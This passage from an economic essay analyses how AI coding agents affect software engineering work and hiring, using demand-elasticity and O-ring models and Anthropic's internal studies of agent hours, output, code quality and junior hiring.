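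In the example above, A = 1.56. If e is 2, customers buy 2.44 times as much software and employment rises 56 percent. If e is 0.5, they buy only 1.25 times as much and employment falls 20 percent. If e is 1, employment stays the same.

These results assume that engineers' pay is the only cost and stays the same, that the company passes the whole saving on to customers through lower prices, and that e is constant however far the price falls. The cost assumption matters a great deal for an AI company, which also spends heavily on computing. If engineers' pay is only half the cost of a product, making engineers 1.56 times as productive lowers its price by 18 percent. With e = 2, customers then buy 1.49 times as much and the company needs 5 percent fewer engineers, whereas the simple formula gave 56 percent more.

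The value of e is also different for a single company than for its whole industry. A company that cuts its price wins customers from its rivals as well as finding new ones, so it may hire engineers while the industry cuts engineering jobs overall.

Patel doubted that demand for software was responding much. He asked Amodei where the "renaissance of software" was, and said he could not yet see all the new features that cheap coding should have made possible. Amodei answered that large organizations need time to change how they work. That is reasonable, but e is still unknown. Demand can also respond well for a while and then stop responding. Lichtenberg gives the example of bank tellers, who survived the arrival of cash machines at first but declined sharply in number over two decades.

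### When every step has to go well

So far, this section has treated tasks as separate blocks of time, but in many jobs they depend on one another. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas, a University of Chicago economist whose arguments Amodei drew on in May, gives the example of a programmer, for whom doing most of the job well isn't enough if the code only partly works. The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who named his model after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

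*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's model to machines. In this model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

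A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. An engineer divides the week equally among design, coding and review, and the quality of each step equals the share of the week it gets. The product's quality is the three multiplied together, 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.037. If a machine takes over the coding and does it as well as the engineer did, the engineer can spend half the week on each of the other steps. Quality then rises to 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 0.083, which is 2.25 times as high. Even a machine that coded half as well would raise quality slightly. If the machine later becomes twice as good, any given improvement in the engineer's review would raise the product's quality by twice as much as before.

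Gans and Goldfarb conclude that this is how pay can rise while a company automates part of a job. They also find that measures of a job's exposure to AI overstate job losses if they just add up the tasks AI can do. Anthropic has such a measure, observed exposure, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI is already being used for. *Labor market impacts of AI*, by Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), ranks computer programmers highest on this measure, with 75 percent of their work covered. Massenkoff and McCrory note that if the O-ring model describes jobs best, employment might change only once AI has entered every task to some degree. In July, according to Lichtenberg, McCrory found no occupation in the US Labor Department's database in which Claude handled all the tasks. If the O-ring model is right, it is unsurprising that companies still hire programmers, but it would be a mistake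 to expect them to keep doing so once AI reaches the remaining quarter of the work.

The change might also come suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes the benefit of automating the next, so even if the machines improve smoothly, a company may have to automate several tasks at once for automation to be profitable. Its hiring could hold steady for years and then drop.

Better work doesn't guarantee more jobs, however. If customers are content with the old quality, a company can produce it with fewer engineers. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans makes a similar point about lawyers, who might end up with better work or simply less of it.

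The other reason is that people may lose even the steps they do better than AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighboring steps as a "chain". Suppose a person can test a piece of code in 10 minutes and an AI agent needs the equivalent of 12, but handing the code to the person and back takes another 5. The company saves 3 minutes by leaving the test to the agent. Consistent with this, Demirer and colleagues find that in real workflows AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the steps next to it. An engineer's remaining tasks are therefore safer if they are next to each other, as the tasks involved in deciding what to build might be, than if they are scattered among tasks that AI already does.

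### Automation changes who can do the job

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation's effect on a job depends on whether it removes the easier or the harder tasks. In their model, workers must be able to do every task that remains in their occupation. Automating the easy tasks makes the job more demanding, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. Automating the hard tasks lets more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls.

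Their main example compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States, who both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking.

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
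| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured expertise from descriptions of each task, treating rare and specialized vocabulary as a sign of expert work. They also found that occupations which gained tasks grew, so new duties such as supervising coding agents could increase demand for engineers.

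Writing routine code is probably the easier part of a senior engineer's job. Automating that code should make experienced engineers scarcer and better paid, and leave less room for beginners. But this does not explain why the number of engineers would grow, because in the model, employment in an occupation falls when its requirements rise. A rich company can still outbid others for the people who qualify. The salary band in the April headlines does not confirm the theory either, since it was not new.

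Autor and Thompson assume that e is greater than 1. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen simply because each clerk could do more and employers had no use for more accounting. The pattern could also reverse for engineers. If AI learns to design systems and judge them well, the work left for people becomes easier. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains that newly qualified workers then tend to push pay down.

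### Growth can hide a falling need for engineers

A company that grows fast enough will hire engineers even if it needs far fewer per unit of output. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, reached $1 billion in 2024 and was $9 billion to $10 billion by the end of 2025. He said it added "another few billion" in January 2026.

From late 2023 to late 2025, the number of Anthropic employees per million dollars of revenue fell from as many as two to about 0.25, even though the company's staff grew more than elevenfold.

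Automation may not have caused that fall. Anthropic can sell a finished model to many more customers without many more engineers, and the staff figures include everyone from researchers to salespeople. But the figures show that growth can hide a large drop in the number of engineers needed per dollar of revenue. If "a few billion" means three, annualized revenue rose from about $10 billion to $13 billion in January alone. The number needed per dollar could have dropped 23 percent that month while Anthropic still needed as many engineers as before.

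If AI reduces the engineers needed per dollar of revenue by 75 percent over a whole year, the number of engineers the company needs depends on how fast its revenue grows. If revenue grows tenfold, as it did in each of the two previous years, the company needs 2.5 times as many engineers. If revenue grows fivefold, it needs 25 percent more, and if revenue only doubles, it needs half as many. Amodei guessed that Anthropic's growth would slow somewhat during 2026, so its hiring could weaken without any new advance in automation.

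### What happens to the last 10 percent?

Amodei made his argument about the last 10 percent in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, before he used it in New York in May 2026. He wrote that as long as AI is better at only 90 percent of a job, the remaining "10%" expands "to continue to employ almost everyone". He added that in the long run AI would become so effective and cheap that this would no longer be true.

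He gave a fuller version in *The Adolescence of Technology*, using farming as his example. Better plows first made farmers more productive. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole tasks, and farmers did more of what was left. Farm employment collapsed only when machines did nearly everything.

Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the same course. One reason is its speed, and another is that it may also be good at the new jobs people would move to. The reason most relevant to the last 10 percent is that AI companies look for the tasks their models still can't do. In his example, a machine makes widgets but a person still has to load the raw material. That machine will never learn to load itself, but when an AI model lacks a skill, its developer measures the gap, collects tasks that require the skill and trains the next model on them.

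Let h be the human time needed per unit of software, relative to the time needed before automation. In the first example, h was 0.64. Output per engineer is 1/h, so if machines cost nothing, the number of engineers needed is h^(1 − e). If machines cost c per unit of software, as a fraction of the old price, the new price is h + c, which can't fall below c. The number of engineers needed is then h / (h + c)^e. The table starts from 100 engineers.

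| Human time left per unit | e = 0.5, free machines | e = 2, free machines | e = 2, machines cost 5 percent of the old price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 32 | 1,000 | 444 |
| 5 percent | 22 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 1 percent | 10 | 10,000 | 278 |
| 0.1 percent | 3 | 100,000 | 38 |

With free machines and e = 2, employment grows without limit, but only if customers buy a million times as much software by the last row. The final column is more realistic. Employment rises fivefold, peaks when people do 5 percent of the work, and then collapses. By that point the price can't fall much further, so sales level off at about 400 times the original amount while each unit keeps needing less human time. If machines cost anything at all, the number of engineers eventually falls to zero, however elastic demand is. A company near the peak would still be hiring, and no one could tell from its hiring that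 a fall was coming.

The O-ring argument fails at the same point, because people gain from better machines only while they still have an essential task of their own to improve. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a whole economy in which tasks depend on one another and machines improve as data accumulates. If that improvement has no upper limit, the economy ends up fully automated and all production comes from capital.

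Amodei doubts that comparative advantage would help people much, though it might still leave them something to do. If AI is thousands of times as productive as a person, even a tiny cost of dealing with people could make them not worth hiring, and those who did find work might earn very little.

Much therefore depends on whether AI developers can fix every weakness in their models. Amodei's evidence is that they have fixed most known weaknesses within months, such as image models drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers. But errors like that are easy to spot. He told Patel that his uncertainty was about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He counts software engineering among the verifiable tasks, which is fair for code that has to pass a test. Deciding what to build, or whether a design will still make sense in three years,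 is much harder to check, and engineers have kept that work so far. The last 10 percent of the job may well take longer to automate than the first 90 percent did, though nothing in the economics guarantees it.

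## How has the work of Anthropic's engineers changed?

Anthropic's engineers write much less code by hand than they did in early 2025, and spend more of their time instructing, checking and coordinating AI agents. Most of the evidence comes from two studies the company made of its own staff. It ran the first in August 2025 and published the second in October 2026, ahead of an expected stock market listing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports outside researchers' doubts about the motives behind the second study.

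### August 2025: working alongside Claude

For the earlier study, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analyzed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from February and August of that year. It published the results in December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*.

On average, respondents said that they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and that it made them 50 percent more productive. They estimated that a year earlier these figures were 28 and 20 percent. One in seven thought that Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

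These estimates may well be too high. The survey wasn't anonymous, and employees of an AI company were judging its main product. About half of the respondents had answered a post in the company's internal chat, which probably attracted people with strong views about Claude. Anthropic also acknowledged a METR study in which experienced programmers, working on code they knew well, overestimated how much AI helped them.

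Its firmer evidence was that each engineer merged 67 percent more pull requests per day after the engineering department adopted Claude Code. But this before-and-after comparison includes the effect of anything else that changed at the company in those months.

Even if each engineer did produce 50 percent more, Anthropic's AI development as a whole may have sped up by much less, because its pace also depends on things like how long experiments take. Amodei put the total speed-up that summer at only about 5 percent.

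Some of the extra output was also lower-priority work. Respondents estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. Since they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, that is about 16 percent of everything they did. The added work included data dashboards, documentation, extra tests and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. This is a small example of the demand effect described earlier, though it doesn't show how much the company would have paid for that work.

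More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of their work to Claude. Some took the phrase to mean no checking, and others took it to mean light checking. Engineers mostly handed over tasks that were easy to verify, unimportant or boring, and kept design decisions and anything that required knowledge of the organization. They reported the smallest productivity gains in design and planning.

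This division was already shifting. In the February transcripts, Claude Code took about 10 actions in a row before a person stepped in, compared with about 21 in the August transcripts. Design and planning rose from 1 to 10 percent of its use, and building new features rose from 14 to 37 percent. These percentages are shares of a sample, so they don't show how much the total amount of this work grew.

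Several engineers worried about what Anthropic called the "paradox of supervision". Checking Claude's code takes the skills that people develop by writing code, and the engineers were getting less practice. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest. Only an experienced person would have seen the problem. Some senior engineers also noticed that junior colleagues asked them fewer questions, because they now asked Claude instead.

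### What six agent hours for every employee hour means

By the time of the second study, many engineers were directing several agents at once. Wilmers and his colleagues combined staff records, logs of AI use, output figures, calendars, internal messages, a staff survey and hiring managers' scorecards from job interviews. They also interviewed 17 employees. These data are a big improvement on those in the first study, which relied heavily on what people said about themselves.

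The figure that drew the most attention concerns agent hours, the time that AI agents spend working, added up across all agents running at once. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive agents, which an employee directs, logged six hours for every hour that human employees worked. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organizations. Both ratios exclude agents that run without an employee directing them. With those included, agent hours had already overtaken human hours in March.

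Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that the ratio is the running time of agents' interactive sessions, excluding waits longer than 30 minutes, divided by employees' working hours, assumed to be 40 a week each. If Anthropic's staff work 50 hours a week, the ratio falls from 6 to 4.8.

The shorter waits may matter more. Agents spend about 80 percent of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. If waits of up to 30 minutes count as agent hours, some of the six hours are idle. At the extreme, if all of the waiting were in these short pauses, agents would be active for only 1.2 hours per employee hour. If the count excludes all waiting, they are active for all six.

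Even six hours of uninterrupted activity would not mean six times the output. If an engineer has eight agents look for the same fault for three hours and keeps the best answer, that adds 24 agent hours for one repair. If a new model finds the fault in half the time, agent hours drop to 12 for the same result. The ratio measures how heavily Anthropic's staff use agents, but it reveals very little about how much of the company's work agents do.

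### Did the engineers produce more?

Output per employee rose by different amounts in different jobs. Dominguez reports that commits per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Queries per data scientist and contracts per legal employee rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, deals per salesperson to 1.7 times, and hires per recruiter to 1.4 times.

The number of commits increased the most, but it is also the easiest measure to inflate. An agent can split the same work into any number of commits, whereas a signed contract or a new employee requires somebody outside the company to agree. Wilmers and his colleagues caution that "more code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact", and Dominguez trusts the commit figure less than any other number in the study.

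Anthropic was also growing quickly and releasing better models, so commits might have risen somewhat even among engineers who didn't use agents. To separate these effects, the researchers followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and compared them with 74 who had not yet adopted them. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that they used fixed effects for each person and each month. The person effects remove lasting differences between engineers, such as one always committing more often than another. The month effects remove changes that affect everyone at once, such as a big product launch.

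Suppose the adopters go from 20 commits a month to 50, while the others go from 30 to 36. The adopters gained 30 commits, but the others gained 6 without agents, so the estimated effect of adoption is 24 commits a month. The groups' different starting levels don't affect this estimate.

In the real data, output rose soon after engineers adopted agents, and the increase was unlikely to be due to chance. But the engineers chose when to adopt, and the method can't correct for that. Someone might start using agents in the same month as a project that involves a lot of coding, and would have committed more code anyway. The 74 others may also be unusual, because people who hadn't adopted agents at a company that makes one may have work that agents aren't suited to. And if they had to review the adopters' extra code, they would have had less time to write their own, which would make the effect of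 agents look larger than it was.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that agents raised engineers' output, but weaker evidence of how much. Microsoft's experience suggests a smaller effect at an ordinary software company. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026, when the company introduced Claude Code and a similar tool from GitHub. Engineers who adopted the tools merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted throughout the four-month study.

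The two results measure different things. Anthropic's fivefold increase is the total change since December, including the effects of better models and engineers learning to run many agents, while Microsoft's 24 percent is the estimated effect of adopting the tools. The number of pull requests is also harder to increase than the number of commits. Still, the gap is wide enough that the fivefold figure is a poor guide to what other employers should expect.

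### Was the extra code any good?

To check whether agents were simply producing a lot of bad code, Wilmers and his colleagues measured how much code was deleted or reverted within 90 days. They compared code that agents wrote with code that the same employee wrote by hand, in the same month and in the same directory of the codebase. According to Wallstreetcn, they found no statistically significant difference.

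This comparison is careful because it holds the engineer's skill and the part of the codebase constant. It would have revealed a serious drop in quality that people notice within three months, but it is less suited to finding a design that causes trouble a year later. Engineers may also have given agents the easier tasks, as they did in 2025, in which case equal removal rates would mean that agents did slightly worse on comparable work. Code can also survive because nobody has looked at it closely.

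At a constant failure rate, more code also means more failures. If engineers have to remove 3 percent of changes, they remove 3 out of 100 and 15 out of 500. Someone has to find the extra 12, and keeping up with that volume has become a job in itself.

*When agents scale, human-sized systems break first (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026) gives an example that Anthropic's engineers described in October. The company merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. Git, the program that most software teams use to record and combine their changes, could not handle the volume. Anthropic built a replacement, and a team of seven spent five months moving the codebase to it. Agents probably wrote much of the code that overloaded Git, so in this case automation created new work for engineers.

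### Human attention as the limit

The finding that agents wait about 80 percent of the time explains why faster models alone now help less. This is Amdahl's law again, with human attention as the part that hasn't sped up. In a 100-minute session, the agent works for 20 minutes and waits for a person for 80, so a model that is twice as fast shortens the session to 90 minutes, while a person who answers twice as fast shortens it to 60.

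However, an idle agent is much less of a waste than an idle employee. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An engineer who leaves four agents waiting while thinking hard about a fifth agent's work may be using the time well. The waiting is a problem only if it delays something important.

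Engineers can't solve it by reading faster. Wilmers and his colleagues converted the agents' output into reading time, assuming 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the results for several departments:

| Department | Hours needed to read one person's weekly agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30 percent |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65 percent |
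| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108 percent |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060 percent |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the output. Nobody needs to read all of it, but someone has to decide which parts to read, and that takes judgment about where mistakes would be harmful.

Agents don't signal well how urgent their requests are, so they are little help with this decision. One engineer compared them to children who announce "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" with as much alarm as if they were bleeding. Another employee spoke of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

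### Managing agents

Employees have responded by doing more meta-work, which means managing agents rather than working on the task itself. They write specifications for groups of agents, set agents to review one another's output, and build tools to monitor the agents. One group had an agent sort other agents' requests. Meta-work rose from 10 percent of interactive Claude sessions in the fall of 2025 to 22 percent in the spring of 2026, and was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29 percent. Dominguez reports that employees had built up 8,500 standing instructions for their agents, up from a few hundred a year earlier.

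Bot Mutiny describes the 22 percent as a share of employees' time, but the study counted sessions. A session can last two minutes or a whole afternoon, so the figure can't show how many hours people spend on management. Still, the staff survey of April 2026 also suggests a shift toward management. Employees explained in their own words how AI had changed their days, and in 20 percent of the answers they described a move from doing the work to managing Claudes.

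In *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026), three Anthropic engineers describe an August 2026 sprint to speed up the company's website and desktop app. The team worked from a single chat channel, with Claude taking part in every thread, and shipped 3,000 changes. The time before a user could start typing on a newly loaded page fell from 3.1 seconds to 0.55 at the 75th percentile, meaning three quarters of page loads were at least that fast.

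Claude built the benchmarks for measuring speed. The engineers concentrated on four things that users do most, set up guardrails and directed the work. Reviewing all 3,000 changes at five minutes each would have taken one person 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. The task suited agents unusually well because it is easy to measure whether a page has become faster. Engineers have no such test for whether a new feature is worth building, so they have to decide that among themselves.

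That may be one reason they spend more time in meetings. The median employee's meeting time rose 20 percent in a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a figure of 16 percent for technical staff who don't manage anyone, so part of the overall increase reflects the company's growth and its hiring outside engineering. Wilmers and his colleagues suggest that engineers now do more strategic work, which takes more discussion. But a company that triples in size in a year would probably hold more meetings even without AI, and the calendar data can't separate the two causes.

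## Whom has Anthropic been hiring?

Anthropic has been hiring mostly experienced people for its technical departments and has added sales, finance and recruiting staff even faster than engineers. In the October 2026 study, which Token Runner quotes at length, Wilmers and colleagues report that junior employees fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires after early 2025, and from 21 to 14 percent of technical staff. "Junior" means the lower job levels in those departments, so it may include people with a few years of experience as well as new graduates.

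### Fewer beginners or a smaller share?

The number of entry-level technical staff at Anthropic almost certainly rose, even though their share fell. Bot Mutiny writes that entry-level technical "headcount dropped from about 21% to 14%", which is easy to misread as meaning that Anthropic got rid of junior staff.

Suppose a company of 1,000 people triples in size, as Anthropic did in a year, while technical staff fall from 61 to 56 percent of all employees and juniors fall from 21 to 14 percent of technical staff, as they did at Anthropic. The number of junior technical employees would rise from about 128 (1,000 × 0.61 × 0.21) to about 235 (3,000 × 0.56 × 0.14). This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's junior share fell over a longer period than the year in which the company tripled.

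EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) cites Anthropic's stock market filing for a workforce of roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. The last two columns below apply the study's percentages to those totals to give rough estimates for the company itself, although the dates don't match exactly.

| | Example, start | Example, end | Anthropic, end of 2024 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
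|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 3,000 | 940 | 5,300 |
| Technical staff | 610 | 1,680 | about 570 | about 2,970 |
| Junior technical staff | 128 | 235 | about 120 | about 415 |
| Other technical staff | 482 | 1,445 | about 450 | about 2,550 |

By this estimate, Anthropic has more than three times as many junior technical employees as it had at the end of 2024, and five to six times as many mid-level and senior ones.

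If juniors once made up 27 of every 100 technical hires at Anthropic and now make up only 9, the company has to make 300 technical hires to take on 27 juniors. The number of junior hires therefore fell unless technical hiring at least tripled.

Hiring probably didn't quite triple. Anthropic had about 2,300 employees in late 2025, so it grew by about 1,400 people that year and by 3,000 in the first nine months of 2026. That is nearly three times as many per month, and technical hiring grew more slowly than the rest. This suggests that Anthropic was hiring slightly fewer juniors per month in 2026 than in 2025. But the 27 percent dates from early 2025, when hiring was probably slower than later in the year, so the number of juniors hired per month may have barely changed even though their share fell by two thirds.

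The junior share of hires is still a better guide to a beginner's chances than the junior share of staff. The share of staff also falls when Anthropic promotes someone out of the lower levels, even if its hiring hasn't changed.

### From December to April

Demand for junior staff weakened in the months just before the April headlines. Wilmers and his colleagues write that postings for juniors had fallen "particularly sharply since December 2025", but don't say by how much. In January 2026, the month of Amodei's Davos remark about needing fewer junior people, employees in the core technical functions began to talk about declining demand for junior colleagues. By April, according to the study, engineering and research teams had "deemphasized hiring for lower band technical positions".

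Wallstreetcn explains this by reporting that teams that used Claude heavily found they could leave more and more routine engineering to it, such as basic coding and tracking down bugs. The change was especially marked for performance engineers, who make software run faster on the same hardware. One employee told the researchers that it changed, almost overnight, the kind of people the team needed. Anthropic still recruited performance engineers, and Garg's article named them among the jobs open in April.

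News outlets were therefore reporting a hiring spree in the same month that Anthropic's engineering teams had moved away from hiring at lower levels. Two software engineering titles on the careers page also became "senior" ones that month, which is consistent with this shift, though two titles are weak evidence on their own.

Anthropic also surveyed its managers in April. Around a third of those in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI. Most managers said AI had led them to look for different skills.

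"Hiring less" could mean less than last year or less than the manager would have hired without AI. A manager with a team of five who hires seven more people instead of ten because of AI is hiring less in the second sense, but the team still more than doubles. The survey is therefore compatible with the company's rapid growth, and it doesn't show how many jobs Anthropic would have created without AI. Most managers in both groups did not report hiring less.

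### Why experience is worth more

Hiring managers now give more weight to autonomy and judgment, and less to knowledge of a technical field and the ability to implement a design. DoNews' *Anthropic人均创收达Meta、谷歌高速增长期2-4倍* (2026), a short Chinese news item on the study, adds the ability to work with AI to the qualities given more weight.

Some of the new criteria could, in principle, help beginners. A recent graduate can't have ten years' knowledge of databases, but may be independent and very good at directing agents. Judgment is harder to acquire without experience, though, and the fall in junior hiring suggests that it has mattered more than those qualities. The criteria also suit engineers who now spend much of their time directing and checking agents.

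Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, similarly told the magazine Reason that the company was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". According to The Decoder's summary of the interview, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does that work.

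A hypothetical example shows why this favors experience. Suppose 30% of an experienced researcher's ideas lead to something useful, compared with 15% of a beginner's. If each can test ten ideas a month, the experienced researcher produces 1.5 more useful results. If agents let each of them test 100, the difference is 15. The experienced researcher is still twice as good, but the company now gains ten times as much by choosing that person over the beginner, so it can justify a much bigger difference in pay. Hiring the experienced researcher also wastes less computing on ideas that fail.

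Clark's account may explain why more machine-learning managers than software managers reported hiring less. That difference is otherwise surprising, given how much of the coding Claude does. If junior researchers mainly ran other people's experiments, agents could take over a large part of their work at once. The Decoder's headline is exaggerated, though, because juniors still make up nine percent of Anthropic's technical hires.

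Anthropic can also easily afford experienced people. According to EconoTimes, it spent $3.2 billion on personnel and $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, out of revenue of $16.3 billion. Since it spends almost three times as much on computing as on staff, it makes sense to pay extra for people who use that computing well.

### Revenue per employee

Wilmers and his colleagues also compared Anthropic with Meta and Google five years after those companies were founded. According to DoNews, Anthropic's revenue per employee was $9 million in April 2026, compared with $2.55 million at Meta and $2.11 million at Google, adjusted for inflation. DoNews describes Anthropic's figure as two to four times higher, but by the numbers it reports, the figure is 3.5 times Meta's and 4.3 times Google's. The DoNews item was generated automatically, so the details may be unreliable.

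The filing gives a lower figure for Anthropic, $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the twelve months to September 2026. The April number was probably a month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which gives a higher figure than a full year's sales when a company is growing fast. The lower figure is still about twice Meta's current estimated $3.2 million and more than two and a half times Google's $2.5 million, according to a DoNews report on the filing.

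These comparisons are weak evidence of how hard or how well people at Anthropic work. Revenue per employee leaves out the cost of computing, on which Anthropic spent more than half of its revenue in the first half of 2026. A company that rents out expensive machines can have very high revenue per employee without its staff being unusually productive.

In the twelve months to September 2025, Anthropic's revenue per employee was $1.4 million, or about 0.71 employees per million dollars of revenue. That ratio has since fallen by almost 80 percent, to 0.15, while the workforce has roughly tripled. Revenue grew fast enough for the company to keep hiring anyway, as it had in the two years before.

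### Hiring outside the technical departments

Technical hiring "has continued growing in absolute terms", according to Wilmers and his colleagues, but hiring in sales, finance and recruiting has grown faster. Applying the shares to the filing's headcounts, as before, suggests that the technical staff grew about fivefold and the rest of the staff more than sixfold.

According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Anthropic gives two reasons for its falling share of technical vacancies. One is that business departments naturally expand as a company grows. That is convincing, because Denain and Hutcheson found a similar change at OpenAI, where the share of vacancies in sales and related work rose from 18 to 28 percent in a year, close to the rise at Anthropic.

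The other reason is that coding tools increasingly let people outside the technical departments build software themselves. If a finance employee makes a reporting tool with Claude, Anthropic may need one fewer engineer to handle such requests, and the employee isn't counted as technical staff. This has probably mattered less than the growth in sales so far, but it makes "technical" a less reliable label for the people who produce software.

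Not every department outside engineering has grown quickly. Support functions such as administration and human resources usually grow with a company, but Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic has kept its clerical staff small by using AI assistants, automated checks and outside contractors who handle support requests. One administrative assistant built an agent to manage calendars and sort email. The employee thought the team was already past using Claude to help with entry-level administrative work and was moving on to planning and coordination.

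When Anthropic contracts another company to answer requests, its own payroll stays small, but people may still be doing the work. Its small clerical staff is therefore evidence partly of automation and partly of outsourcing.

Anthropic also fills some of its new positions from within. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a product design team that used to write short text for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page. In the spring of 2026 the team began using AI for this, and its members moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Among employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year, the chance of changing departments in a given month was 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025. These moves benefit the employees who make them, but the positions they fill are not open to outside applicants. Wilmers and his colleagues acknowledge that protecting existing employees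 "will not benefit those not hired to begin with".

### Is AI really the reason?

Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the study's motive and framing. Anthropic published the study shortly before selling shares to the public and did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment.

Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November. The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. Investors will pay more for those shares if they believe that Claude can do the work of well-paid employees, and a study in which Claude does such work at Anthropic helps to persuade them. The study also includes speculation about one-person startups that direct "swarms of agents to rake in billions in revenue", which reads more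 like a sales pitch than a finding about Anthropic's staff.

The motive is a good reason to be careful with Anthropic's explanations, but a weaker reason to doubt the percentages. These come from staff records, and false figures would be a serious risk for a company about to sell shares. The study also contains things that a pure advertisement would leave out, such as its caution about the commit figures and the attention it draws to how few beginners Anthropic hires.

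The objection to the framing is stronger. In their summary of the main findings, Wilmers and his colleagues write only that the junior share fell while agents' working hours "rapidly expanded". The growth in agents' hours need not have caused the fall, and much else changed at Anthropic in those months. Bot Mutiny's headline, that AI agents "cut" entry-level hiring, presents the agents as the cause.

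Anthropic might have hired fewer juniors even without AI. As it became richer and better known, it could attract experienced people who would not have joined a smaller company in early 2025. It also had harder problems to solve, with many more customers depending on its systems. Its starting share of juniors, 27 percent, looks high for the industry, while 9 percent looks fairly ordinary. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks technology hiring, found that new graduates made up 7 percent of hires at the biggest technology companies and under 6 percent at startups. Anthropic's juniors are a broader group than new graduates, though, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

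SignalFire's own explanation for the scarcity of junior jobs fits Anthropic less well. As Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) summarizes it, technology companies hired too many people when borrowing was cheap, then had to cut spending and came to prefer people with proven experience. Anthropic was not short of money, but it may have benefited from other companies' cuts, which left experienced engineers looking for work.

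Comparing departments should help separate these explanations. If Anthropic was simply maturing, its hiring should have become more senior everywhere, including in departments that make little use of Claude. If AI was the cause, the change should be greatest where Claude does the most demanding work. According to Wallstreetcn, the study found that the number of junior employees grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex tasks.

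That favors AI as an explanation but doesn't prove it. The jobs with the most complex use of Claude are probably also the research and engineering jobs to which Anthropic's new wealth and reputation attract the most experienced applicants. The non-technical departments aren't a comparison group free of AI's effects either, because their staff use agents too and Anthropic has held down clerical hiring there.

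The timing and the managers' answers are some further evidence that AI reduced junior hiring. A company usually matures gradually, but junior postings fell sharply from December 2025, and a substantial minority of managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Managers at an AI company may be quick to credit AI, but they also know better than anyone else why they didn't open a position. AI was probably a major cause of the fall in junior hiring after December. Its role in the decline earlier in 2025 is much less certain, because engineers were still telling Anthropic at that time that they could fully hand over only a small part of their work.

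## Are other employers hiring fewer software engineers?

US companies hired fewer than half as many software engineers in the year to April 2026 as at the peak in 2022, and employment has fallen sharply among the youngest developers. Job openings for engineers recovered somewhat after early 2025, but by November 2026 they had almost stopped growing. AI is probably one reason beginners are struggling, but it can't have started the wider decline, which began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

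### Openings and hires

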